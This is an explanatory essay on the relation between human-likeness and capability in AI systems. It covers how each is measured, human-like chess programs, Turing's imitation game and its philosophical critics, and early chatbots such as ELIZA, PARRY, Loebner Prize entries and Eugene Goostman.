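# How human-likeness and capability are related in AI systems

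## What human-likeness and capability mean, and how each is measured

The human-likeness of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is how closely its behaviour matches that of a stated group of people, on a stated task, by a stated measure. Its capability is how well it achieves the goal of a task, by whatever method. Writers on AI have often treated the two as one, at least since 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person. Engineers have since built chatbots that pass for people, chess programs that no person can beat, and language models, which learn from human writing and arguably have both properties.

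Two assumptions connect human-likeness with capability in everyday thinking:

1. If a system is hard to tell from people, it is highly capable.
2. If a system is highly capable, it behaves like people.

Claims (1) and (2) are converses, and either could be true while the other is false. A weak system that passes for a person counts against (1) but not (2), while a strong system that behaves quite unlike people counts against (2) but not (1).

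Chess can illustrate every combination of human-likeness and capability. A program that picks legal moves at random is neither human-like nor capable. An ordinary chess engine is capable but not very human-like, because it plays many moves that people would not. A program that reproduces a beginner's moves, including the blunders, is human-like but not capable. A program that played exactly like the world champion would be both. Nobody has built one, but it is possible under the definitions.

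So both conditionals are false if they mean "always". Most people who hold them probably mean only that one property makes the other likely. To test that claim, we need to know how often each combination occurs among the systems people actually build, and how the human-likeness and capability of those systems were measured.

### Likeness of what, and to whom

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "human-level" from "human-like" systems. A human-level system is as accurate as people are, while a human-like system resembles people in its patterns of error, its uncertainty and the spread of its answers, and may be less accurate than they are.

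Likeness of outputs, where the system gives the same answer as a person, is the easiest kind to observe. Likeness of errors also requires the system to make the same mistakes. Suppose a person and a program each label 90 of 100 pictures correctly. If they make the same ten mistakes, they agree on all 100 pictures, but if their mistakes fall on different pictures, they agree on only 80. Their accuracy is 90% either way. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, make this point about experts and machines in general and conclude that they have to be compared case by case.

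Human-likeness can also mean similarity of inner process. A calculator and a schoolchild both get 408 for 17 times 24, but they work it out very differently. Ying and colleagues use a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the representations and steps it uses to solve it, and the physical machinery that carries out those steps. A system can resemble people at only one of these levels. Most tests of AI systems compare only behaviour, and a behavioural match is weak evidence about process because many different processes can produce the same answers.

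Even when only behaviour is measured, a claim that a system is "like people" must specify which people. Chess players of different strengths choose different moves in the same position, so no single program can match them all. McIlroy-Young and colleagues built a set of programs called Maia, each trained on games by players in a narrow rating band. The version for players rated around 1900 predicted 52.9% of those players' moves, but only 46% of the moves of players rated around 1100. Individual players also differ from their group. *Matilda* (2026), which describes a chess program that models individual style, cites earlier work in which a neural network identified particular players from their games with high accuracy. A program could therefore match a rating band well without closely resembling any player in it.

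A test's official answers sometimes don't match the judgments of the people they are supposed to represent. Ying and colleagues took 30 items from each of nine published tests of common sense and social reasoning and gave them to 117 people. On average, the participants' answers agreed with the official ones 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, agreement was 45%, where guessing would give 50%, so a model with a perfect score on that test would disagree with people more often than it agreed with them.

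What counts as human-like also depends on the task. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of video games, concludes that human-likeness is a loose set of criteria that sometimes conflict. For example, one game character may seem human because it moves smoothly, another because it is cautious about risk, and a third because it follows conversational etiquette. If a character meets one criterion, there is little reason to expect it to meet the others.

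When human-likeness is measured by people's impressions, the result depends on who is judging. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports on 1,100 participants who said what had made a chatbot feel human to them, or not. The features they mentioned varied by country. Technology workers interviewed for *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (2025) also meant different things by "humanlike". Some meant conversational back-and-forth, and others meant the sophistication of the tasks a system could do. The second meaning is a problem for anyone testing the first conditional. If judges call a system human-like partly because it does difficult things, their ratings will rise with capability whether or not the system behaves as people do.

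How human-like a program seems also depends on how long a judge observes it. If 60% of people give the same answer to a question, a program that always gives that answer looks ordinary after one reply. But ten different people would all give that answer only 0.6% of the time (0.6^10), so a judge who sees ten replies from the program has good reason for suspicion. Longer observation also exposes new kinds of behaviour. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) counts thinking time and the decision to resign as parts of human-like chess, and a program could match human moves closely while getting both wrong.

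The highest degree of human-likeness is indistinguishability, which means that specified judges, given a specified amount of time, cannot tell the system from a person better than by guessing. A claim of indistinguishability has no definite meaning unless both the judges and the time are specified.

### Three measures

The usual measure of human-likeness in game programs is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which a program's first choice is the move the human player made. *Chessformer* (2026), which introduces the third generation of Maia, calls it the standard metric. McIlroy-Young and colleagues computed it on roughly 500,000 positions for each rating band. They excluded each game's opening moves, which many players know by heart, and moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock, which may be close to random. The 52.9% above is a move-matching accuracy.

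Move-matching accuracy counts only a model's first choice, so a model that gave the human move almost as much probability as its first choice scores no better than one that gave it none. Log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what the person actually did, averaged over many responses. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, and higher values mean a closer fit. Many papers drop the minus sign and report a "negative log-likelihood", for which lower is better.

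In *Centaur*, for example, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a large language model on more than ten million choices that people had made in 160 psychology experiments. On the choices of people who were not in the training data, the fine-tuned model had an average log-likelihood of −0.44, compared with −0.58 for the original. A model that gave every actual response a probability of 64% would score −0.44, and one that gave 56% would score −0.58. These scores can rank models on the same data, but they are hard to compare across tasks, because a choice among many options is harder to predict than a choice between two. The fine-tuned model scored −1.65 on a set of logic problems.

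For capability in games the common measure is the Elo rating, a scale of playing strength on which only differences have a meaning. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. With a lead of 200 points the expected score is 0.76. Glickman and Doan (2025), in *The US Chess Rating system*, give this formula for established players in the United States. FIDE (2023), the world chess federation, uses a table instead, and the table also has 0.76 at 200 points.

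An expected score includes draws as well as wins, so a score of 0.76 does not mean a 76% chance of winning. In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, Berg examined about 2.1 million games between strong players and found that equally rated opponents drew between 35% and 55% of the time. He also found that moving first was worth about 35 points, which the formula ignores. These defects are small for most purposes. More importantly, a rating describes results within one pool of players, so 2000 on one website and 2000 on another may be different strengths. The formula also uses only results, so two players with the same rating may play very different moves.

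No score, including an Elo rating, directly shows what a system could do. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate awareness in artificial systems, adopts a definition from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin: a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". The word "tries" needs its scare quotes, but the definition usefully separates capability from performance. A strong chess program instructed to play like a beginner will lose to club players, and those losses reveal little about its strength under other instructions. Poor performance by a convincing imitation is therefore better evidence about the imitation than about the limits of the system producing it.

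### How training favours one property or the other

Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce recorded human choices. In chess, the system receives a position and the move a person made in it, and training raises the probability that the system gives to that move. Reinforcement learning rewards results, such as a won game, whether or not the system acts as people do. Self-play is reinforcement learning in which a program plays against copies of itself, and it can work without any human games.

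Either method can produce a policy network, a neural network that gives each possible move a probability. Many programs combine this network with tree search, examining the positions that can follow from a move before they choose. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) write in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that imitation learning predicts human actions well but may fall short of expert strength, while self-play with search is strong but can produce play that people find hard to understand. Their method aims for both strength and similarity to human play.

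Language models go through both kinds of training. A base model has learned only to predict text, and since people wrote most of that text, this is imitation learning on a very large scale. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model, often with a lot of reinforcement learning. It therefore matters whether an experiment on "a language model" used one trained almost entirely by imitation or one also trained extensively for results.

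### One position, three programs

An example with invented numbers shows how much the measures can differ. In one position, people choose move A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.1. Move A wins 50% of the time, B 55% and C 70%.

A perfect mimic plays each move as often as people do, so it wins 0.6 × 50% + 0.3 × 55% + 0.1 × 70% = 53.5% of the time. The probability that it picks the same move as a randomly chosen person is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. Each of the other two programs always plays the same move.

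| Program | Wins | Matches a person's move |
|---|---|---|
| Samples moves as people do | 53.5% | 46% |
| Always plays A | 50% | 60% |
| Always plays C | 70% | 10% |

Of the three programs, the one that always predicts A is best at predicting a person's move, the one that samples is best at mimicking people, and the one that always chooses C is best at playing the game. The program that always chooses C is also the worst of the three at matching people.

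A perfect mimic would match people only 46% of the time here, which is as often as two people chosen at random would agree with each other. A mimic that agreed with people more often would be less varied than they are. A moderate move-matching accuracy can therefore reflect variety among people as well as a defect in the program. *UniMaia* (2026), on another program for human-like chess, defines two measures, "top-move accuracy" and "expected accuracy". For a model that knows the human probabilities exactly, top-move accuracy is 60% here. Expected accuracy, the average probability that the model gave to the human move, is 46% for the same model.

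Log-likelihood ranks the programs differently again. Forecasting the true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 scores −0.90 on average, the best possible score. An overconfident forecast of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 has the same top-move accuracy of 60% but scores −1.26. The difference of 0.36 is the KL divergence between people's choices and the forecast, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. The program that always predicts A with certainty is the best predictor only when counting matches. Its log-likelihood is minus infinity, the worst possible score, because it gives zero probability to something that 40% of people do.

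Successful imitation learning would yield a policy network with the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Sampling from this network produces the mimic, while always taking the same network's top choice produces the match-counting predictor. Reinforcement learning, which rewards only wins, would push a program towards C.

The example depends on people's favourite move being the worst of the three. If A and C swap winning rates, always playing A wins 70% of the time, while the mimic wins 63.5%. The best predictor is then also the best player, and it outplays the people whose moves it learned to predict. Something like this may happen in practice. Jacob and colleagues note that the weakest Maia programs, when set to stick closely to their top choices, appear to outperform the players they imitate, probably because different players make different odd mistakes, so those mistakes rarely become the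 top choice. With the same setting, the strongest Maia still appears to play worse than the players it learned from in all but the fastest games.

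## Turing's test and what philosophers said it shows, 1950 to 2007

Turing's test is the most famous attempt to judge a machine by how well it passes for a person. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considers the question of whether machines can think too meaningless to discuss and replaces it with a question about a game.

The imitation game has three players. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who sends them typewritten questions and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, he has a man take the woman's part. Most people now use "Turing test" for a game in which the interrogator must tell a machine from a person.

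Turing set no pass mark, but he predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. A machine that only just met this forecast could still be told apart from people, because interrogators would be right 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* also raises the conceptual question of whether a machine that did this well would have shown any level of thought. Philosophers have mostly argued about conceptual questions like this one, usually with a longer and stricter test in mind.

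*Turing's Brainchild*, an introduction to the paper, likens the test to the net on a basketball hoop, which turns a delicate judgement into an obvious result. The comparison is a little generous, because the result of the imitation game depends on who asks the questions and for how long, while a net moves the same way whoever is watching. Turing knew about at least one such problem. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) quotes a 1952 BBC broadcast in which Turing proposed that each jury should judge many times and sometimes really be dealing with a man, because otherwise the jurors could safely answer "machine" every time.

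### Sufficient but not necessary

Turing considered whether the game is unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a machine would do badly because his slow, inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. Similarly, a machine might fail because it does something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that if a machine can nevertheless play the game well, the objection need not trouble us.

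Turing offered passing his test as a sufficient condition for thinking but not a necessary one, so a machine that fails might still think. If we replace "thinking" with "highly capable", his proposal becomes the claim that a system which is hard to tell from people is highly capable. People often also attribute the converse to him, that a highly capable system will be hard to tell from people, but he conceded that this may well be false because a capable machine could behave quite unlike a person.

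Arithmetic is Turing's clearest example of human-likeness conflicting with capability. Some critics said that an interrogator could identify any machine by setting it sums, because of its "deadly accuracy". Turing replied that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes. One of his sample exchanges fits this remark, although he doesn't comment on it. Asked to add 34957 and 70764, the witness waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621. The correct total is 105721. Forgetting to carry a 1 into the hundreds column, an easy mistake for a person to make, produces the witness's answer.

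A machine that adds instantly and correctly is better at arithmetic than this witness but worse at the game, so we can learn little from the witness's answer about how well it could add if it tried. The answer may be evidence of another ability, though, because only the right kind of mistake is convincing. Turing thought a mechanical fault would probably expose a machine by making it choose an unsuitable kind of mistake. He also expected that a machine taught by a teacher would sometimes make mistakes without being instructed to, because learnt processes do not give completely certain results.

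### How much a question can probe

Turing argues that success at the game requires considerable ability because the interrogator can ask about almost any field of human endeavour. He compares the game to a viva voce, an oral examination that shows whether a candidate understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion".

In Turing's example, a candidate has written a sonnet comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the candidate answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the candidate says nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison. The candidate replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one. Each question depends on the answer before it, so a candidate who had only memorised a speech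 about sonnets would soon fail. The candidate has to combine knowledge of metre, the associations of words and some knowledge of Dickens in unprepared answers.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2004) calls this idea the quick-probe assumption in *Can Machines Think?*, a chapter that first appeared in 1985. The assumption is that nothing could win the imitation game without also being able to do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things. Dennett borrows an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which a committee denies a group a parade permit because "they" advocated violence. Readers take "they" to be the group. With "feared" in place of "advocated", readers would take it to be the committee. The grammar is the same in both cases, so to get the pronoun right a reader has to know something about committees, protests and why anyone refuses a permit. An interrogator can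 keep inventing sentences like this, so a designer cannot prepare for each of them.

This is the strongest argument from the period for the first conditional, and it seems right when the interrogator is determined and can ask about anything, but it depends on both conditions. If the topic is fixed in advance or the interrogator makes small talk, the questions test very little, so a system needs little ability to pass.

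Passing for an ordinary adult requires ordinary competence across a very wide range of subjects, but not excellence in any of them. Another of Turing's specimen questions asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and the witness declines, saying that he never could write poetry. Most people couldn't write a good sonnet either, so the refusal doesn't suggest that the witness is a machine. If "highly capable" means better than most people at something difficult, even a perfect pass is poor evidence that a machine is highly capable.

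Dennett thought the test "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking". Shieber also quotes Dennett's complaint that philosophers had used the test as an excuse to argue over definitions and imaginary counterexamples.

### A table that holds every conversation

The most influential of those counterexamples comes from the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block first points out that human judges may reject an intelligent machine because its answers have a "machinish" style, or accept a mindless one, as people did in short conversations with ELIZA, a program of about two hundred lines. He then grants, for the sake of argument, that we could define a "sensible" reply without using a judge, and that a machine has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything. He argues that even this capacity would not make the machine intelligent.

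His argument works by describing a machine:

1. Fix the length of the test, say at one hour. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite.
2. A team of programmers, with as much time and money as they need, takes every opening remark that the interrogator could type and writes one sensible reply to each. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say.
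3. For each of those replies they list everything that the interrogator could type next, write a reply to each item, and continue until the hour is up.
4. The machine stores the resulting tree. During the test it finds the branch that matches the conversation so far and types out the reply it finds there.

The machine will reply sensibly to whatever the interrogator types, but it only looks up its replies, and Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. He doesn't claim that a machine must work as people do, only that some kinds of processing are too poor to count as intelligent. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved like us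 but had different psychological mechanisms. Shieber traces a sketch of the basic idea to Claude Shannon and John McCarthy in 1956, before Block's paper.

Block's conclusion is about intelligence in the sense of thought or reason, not capability. Judged only by its results, the table is very good at conversation. If Aunt Bertha can do long division or recommend a novel, so can the table. Shieber notes that some philosophers think intelligence is like a cold, because someone can have the symptoms without the germ. Others think it is like fluency in Italian. It would be silly to say that a man who has just talked for an hour in perfect Italian is only pretending to be fluent. Capability is like fluency in this respect. Block's table therefore counts against inferring thought from passing the test, but not against the first conditional, which is about ability.

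Another of Block's examples comes closer to threatening the first conditional. Jones, who knows little about chess, plays two grandmasters at once, with White against one and Black against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game, so that in effect they play each other. He either wins one game and loses the other or draws both, so he always scores one point out of two. Under the Elo formula, that is the expected score of a player as strong as his opponents. His results show ability, but it belongs to the whole arrangement, since Jones would have no moves to copy if one of the grandmasters left. Block's table is different because its programmers finish their work before the test begins and never see the questions.

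### What the size of the table rules out

Nobody could build the table. Suppose the interrogator asks only four questions, each 300 characters long, using only the 26 letters and the space. There are 27^300 possible first questions, or about 10^429. A table with a reply for every possible run of four questions needs 27^1200 entries, or about 10^1718, while the observable universe contains something like 10^80 atoms.

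Most of those strings are gibberish, so Block also estimates the number of conversations made up of sensible sentences. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words. Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, which gives 10^1500 conversations. The tree needs only one reply to each remark, so if half of the 100 sentences are the interrogator's, it has only about 10^750 entries. But even if every atom could store a reply, there would be too few atoms for a sixth question, since five questions need 10^75 entries and six need 10^90.

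Block's main answer is that the table's size doesn't matter, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. He adds that a simpler machine, combining a fairly small tree with some of ELIZA's tricks, might do as well as most people, who misread questions, get bored and ramble. This suggestion is more relevant to actual machines than the table is, because someone could build such a machine.

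Shieber grants that the table is possible in principle and that passing the test therefore does not logically guarantee intelligence. He argues that passing can still be extremely good evidence, and compares it to an interactive proof, an idea from computer science. Suppose someone claims that two large networks of points and lines have different structures. To check, you secretly pick one, scramble its layout and ask the person which one it was. If the structures were the same, the person could only guess, and the chance of k correct answers in a row would be 1/2^k, or about one in a million for twenty. Twenty correct answers would not be a proof in the ordinary sense, but it would be unreasonable to keep doubting the claim.

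Shieber applies similar reasoning to a general capacity. Say that a system has the capacity if it would answer at least half of all possible questions sensibly. We put k questions to it, drawn at random, and pass it if it answers more than three quarters of them well. The probability that a system without the capacity passes is then less than

e^(−k/16).

For 100 questions this is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 questions it is about 1 in 10^27. A table limited to 10^80 entries would cover about one in 10^1638 of the four-question conversations counted above, so random questions would almost certainly fall outside it. If a machine has to fit inside the universe, it could pass only if it can produce suitable replies without having stored them. Shieber calls this size limit an "extraordinarily weak" physical condition, which seems right.

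Sampling is the weak point in applying this to real tests. Few judges ask a hundred questions, and with ten, a system that can answer exactly half of all questions would still pass about 5% of the time. More importantly, judges don't choose questions at random from everything someone could type. They ask common ones, such as where the witness lives or what the weather is like. A program with good answers to these could do far better with such judges than its general capacity would justify. Shieber presents the interactive proof as an analogy, not a formal result about Turing tests, and the analogy works best for a judge who asks many unpredictable questions.

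Shieber concedes Block's conceptual point. The added requirement that a machine must not rely on enormous storage also concerns the machine's insides, and Block had said in advance that anyone who adopted it would be accepting psychologism. Shieber answers that behaviour can show whether a machine meets the requirement. Another reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects more of Block's argument and holds that the table's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

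The limit on storage doesn't exclude another machine Block describes, which works out what you would type by computing the paths of all the particles in your body. This machine need not grow exponentially as the conversation gets longer. Block suggests that it would not be thinking, which seems much less obvious than the same claim about the table. Shieber reports that Block told him in 2002 that his claim about the particle machine goes too far.

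The practical result for the first conditional is fairly modest. No machine can pass a long, unrestricted test using stored replies alone, so one that passes must be able to compose replies to questions its makers did not foresee. Shieber's argument does not rule out a machine using tricks to pass a short test with easy questions.

### The seagull test

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, the psychologist Robert French (1990) accepts that any machine that passed the test would be intelligent, but he objects that almost anything intelligent other than a human would fail it.

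French imagines a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there can't agree on a definition of flying, so they decide to certify that a machine flies only if they can't tell it from a seagull on radar screens, however long they watch. Bullets and soap bubbles rightly fail this test, but so do helicopters, jet aircraft, bats, beetles and albatrosses. The philosophers have a test for flying as seagulls do it, and French thinks Turing's test is likewise a test for intelligence as humans have it.

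The philosophers and Turing could fairly reply that they claimed only a sufficient condition. French argues that such a condition is of little use for studying flight or intelligence in general if hardly anything but a seagull or a human can meet it. The Turing test also doesn't allow for degrees of intelligence. We think of a dog as more intelligent than a sparrow and less intelligent than an eight-year-old child, but all three fail the test. The seagull example is also a direct argument against the second conditional, because a jet aircraft outflies any seagull and nobody would mistake it for one.

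French also argues that the test is much harder than it looks, because an interrogator can detect associations that people are not aware of having. Before the test, the interrogator puts some questions to a sample of people from the same culture. Both candidates then answer the same questions, and the interrogator picks as human the one whose answers are closer to the sample's average. She can measure how quickly each candidate recognises that "butter" is a word, which people do faster if they have just seen "bread". She can also ask them to rate, from 0 to 10, "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal, "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear, or dry leaves as a hiding place. French suggests about 4 for the leaves. He thinks "Flugblogs" is awful because it calls up "ugly", "blob" and "bog", while "Flugly" is rather sweet because it also calls up "snugly" and "cuddly".

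These associations aren't in any dictionary, and French concludes that a machine could acquire them only by experiencing the world as people do. He doesn't expect any computer to do this in the foreseeable future. A decade later, French (2000) still called even the original test "too hard and too anthropocentric", and thought a machine could pass it only by duplicating a person's body, conduct and social life.

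This part of French's case is an empirical prediction, and Turney (2001) disputed it in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, arguing that a computer without a body can answer such questions appropriately by using statistical information. That is plausible, because people who have hidden in leaves or cuddled teddy bears also write about them, and their writing reflects those associations. In the 2020s, language models trained on such writing passed some versions of the Turing test. If Turney is right, French was too pessimistic about how a machine could come to resemble people. But the seagull example doesn't depend on that prediction, because even if one machine could learn to pass, other intelligent machines might not be able to.

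In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the computer scientists Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford applied the complaint to engineering, arguing that passing the test is not a sensible goal for AI research and that pursuing it was harming the field. Turing's arithmetic example suggests why someone might think so. To win the imitation game, a team has to spend time making a good calculator slow and unreliable, and it gets no credit for anything its program does better than people. If the second conditional were true, the team would face no such conflict, because the most capable program it could build would also be the most convincing.

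## Simple programs mistaken for people, 1966 to 2014

Block suggested that a program with a fairly small stock of replies and some of ELIZA's tricks might hold a conversation about as well as most people do. Between 1966 and 2014, several programmers built programs like this. The programs had little ability, but some people who encountered them mistook them for humans. How strongly this counts against the first conditional depends on who those people were, what they could ask and what they expected.

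### ELIZA

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. As Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained, the program rearranges the words of a sentence and has almost no information about what they refer to. It works roughly as follows:

1. The program scans what the user typed for keywords, which its author has listed in a file called a script. It also swaps pronouns, so that "my" becomes "your" and "me" becomes "you".
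2. Keywords have ranks. If a sentence contains several, the program uses the one with the highest rank.
3. Each keyword has templates that split a sentence into parts, and each template has patterns that reassemble the parts into a reply. The program uses the patterns in turn, so it doesn't repeat one until it has used them all.
4. If there is no keyword, the program types a stock remark such as "Please go on", or brings back an altered copy of something the user typed earlier.

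Suppose a user types, "I think everybody at work avoids me." Both "I" and "everybody" are keywords, but "everybody" ranks higher, so ELIZA applies its rule and replies, "Who in particular are you thinking of?" The user answers, "My boss avoids me." ELIZA swaps the pronouns to get "your boss avoids you", stores a copy, and applies a rule for "my" to reply, "Why do you say your boss avoids you?" The user then types, "He sits by the window", which contains no keyword, so ELIZA uses the stored copy to reply, "Earlier you said your boss avoids you."

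If the user had typed "My glorp avoids me", ELIZA would have asked, "Why do you say your glorp avoids you?" So although the last reply might seem shrewd, it doesn't show that ELIZA had connected the seat by the window with the boss's coldness. The only insight in the exchange came from Weizenbaum, who wrote the rule for "everybody" because he had noticed that people who use the word usually have someone specific in mind.

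His best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, a role he chose because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says, "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. In most other conversations, the same remark would sound ignorant or odd.

Weizenbaum reported that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He didn't say how many, and he asked what experimental design would make the observation more rigorous. He thought users supplied much of the apparent understanding themselves, by assuming that their partner had knowledge and insight and interpreting its replies accordingly. This tendency is now called the ELIZA effect. According to a story from the chatbot author Richard Wallace, repeated on a Seton Hill University page, Weizenbaum's secretary was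 outraged to learn that he could read the logs of everyone's conversations. She may have known that ELIZA was a program, since people can confide in something they know isn't human. The ELIZA effect can therefore occur even when users can tell the program from a person.

An interrogator could expose ELIZA in two lines, by typing "I have two sisters" and then "How many sisters do I have?" Weizenbaum wrote that the crucial test of understanding is whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from a conversation, not just continue it. ELIZA can't do this because it discards nearly everything the user types.

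### PARRY and the psychiatrists

In 1971, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues at Stanford University described PARRY, a program that imitated a patient with paranoia in a psychiatric interview. It searched each remark for listed words and phrases and classified the remark as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. An insult raised a variable called anger, a threat raised one called fear, and a third, mistrust, rose with both. The program then picked a ready-made reply from a list that suited the remark, the topic and the levels of the three variables.

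Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients ...*, ran a controlled test of PARRY. Eight experienced psychiatrists each interviewed the program and a real patient by teletype. Colby and Hilf then sent pairs of transcripts, one from the program and one from a patient, to 100 randomly chosen psychiatrists and asked which was which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. In case psychiatrists knew too little about programs to recognize one, Colby and Hilf also sent pairs to 100 members of a computing society. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right.

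Both groups did about as well as chance. But the samples were small, and 21 out of 41 is compatible with a true success rate of about 36% to 66%. Psychiatrists might have had a modest ability to spot the program, too small for this test to detect.

The main weakness is how Colby and Hilf obtained the transcripts. They did not tell the interviewers that one of the patients was a program, because they wanted to avoid irrelevant questions. The judges knew, but they could only read the transcripts, so nobody who was looking for a machine ever questioned the program. Colby and Hilf conceded that their model would fail if expert judges did the interviewing themselves, because of its "linguistic and conceptual limitations".

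PARRY's paranoid character also made its failures look like symptoms. In one transcript, the doctor asks why people stare at the patient, and the program replies, "What about my looks?" When asked how it likes the hospital, it says that it doesn't communicate very much with others. Neither reply answers the question, but the first sounds touchy and the second withdrawn, roughly as a psychiatrist would expect. Weizenbaum parodied the program with a "model" of an autistic patient who never responds, and pointed out that it would run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

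### The Loebner Prize

In November 1991, the Computer Museum in Boston held the first contest for Hugh Loebner's prize for programs that could pass for people. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) gives a critical account of the contest, where Shieber was a referee.

The organisers knew that no program of the time had any chance in an unrestricted test, so they made two rules to help the programs. Each conversation had to stay on a single topic chosen by the program's author, and the judges had to talk naturally, without "trickery or guile". The organisers recruited ten judges through a newspaper advertisement and excluded anyone with special expertise in computer science. Equipment failures reduced the number of hidden humans from four to two, and press deadlines cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven.

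Each judge ranked the six programs and two people from least to most human-like and drew a line where the humans began. On average, both people ranked above every program, but five of the ten judges put the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, on the human side of the line. In all, judges mistook a program for a human eight times out of a possible sixty. One or two of these mistakes may have come from the scoring. The judges knew that at least two participants were human, and only two were, so a judge who mistook a person for a computer had to label at least one program human.

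Weintraub's topic was "whimsical conversation", which is really a style of talking and excuses almost any reply. Nonsense that counted as a failure in the other programs could pass as whimsy in his. Shieber calls the strategy "PARRY's finesse" and thinks Weintraub deserved to win for finding the loophole. After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would unmask his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether it came back later, and then suggested repeating a question several times, but the rule against trickery prohibited both.

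Shieber also complains that the contest rewarded tricks such as random typing errors. He doesn't explain why these worked, but it was probably because people expect a computer to spell perfectly and a person to slip now and then. One of the winning program's replies has a stray bracket in the middle of "prefer" and misspells "therefore". Typing errors are much easier to fake than the arithmetic mistakes Turing described, because almost any slip is believable. *Human-Computer Conversation* reports that the rules at later contests controlled typing speed, so that judges could not identify programs by how fast they typed.

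Three judges mistook one of the two hidden humans, Cynthia Clay, for a computer. She had answered questions about Shakespeare, and at least one of the three thought no human would know so much about him. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that judges may treat unusual ability as evidence of a machine.

Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, concluded from the programs' performance that there had been little progress in the 25 years since ELIZA. Shieber replied with a story about an annual prize for human-powered flight, set up in Leonardo da Vinci's time. The first winner has springs on his shoes. Nobody has time to invent the wing before the next year's contest, so everyone builds bigger springs, and after 25 years the organiser announces that flight has made little progress. On this view, the contest measured how good entrants had become at winning it, which is weak evidence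 about the state of AI. Weintraub's program won again in 1992, with the topic "men vs. women".

Later contests dropped the restriction on topics, but programmers could still choose a convenient character. The 1997 winner narrowly beat a program that claimed to be a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island. Loebner also offered a gold medal for passing a full version of the test, and *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) reports that nobody ever won it.

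### Eugene Goostman

In 2014 the University of Reading organised a Turing test to mark sixty years since Turing's death. One entry was Eugene Goostman, a chatbot by Vladimir Veselov and his team that posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine who wrote English as a foreign language. The conversations lasted five minutes. According to *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016), the chatbot convinced 33% of the judges that it was human.

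The claim that Goostman had "passed" relied on Turing's forecast that interrogators would be right at most 70% of the time. *A Rigorous Turing Test* objects that this was a prediction and was misread at the event as a pass mark. The objection seems right, because the result just fits the forecast even though most judges (67%) could still tell Goostman from a person.

The program's persona weakens the result further. Turing's examiner would have learned little from his questions about the sonnet, because a boy of thirteen writing in a foreign language need not know what it means for a line to scan. He can also misunderstand a question or change the subject without arousing much suspicion. A real boy like this has many abilities that his English would not reveal in five minutes, so the persona lowers what a judge can expect to see far more than it lowers the ability of the person being imitated.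 PARRY had the same advantage, since a paranoid patient who gives short, hostile answers may be able to give better ones.

### Bots in a shooting game

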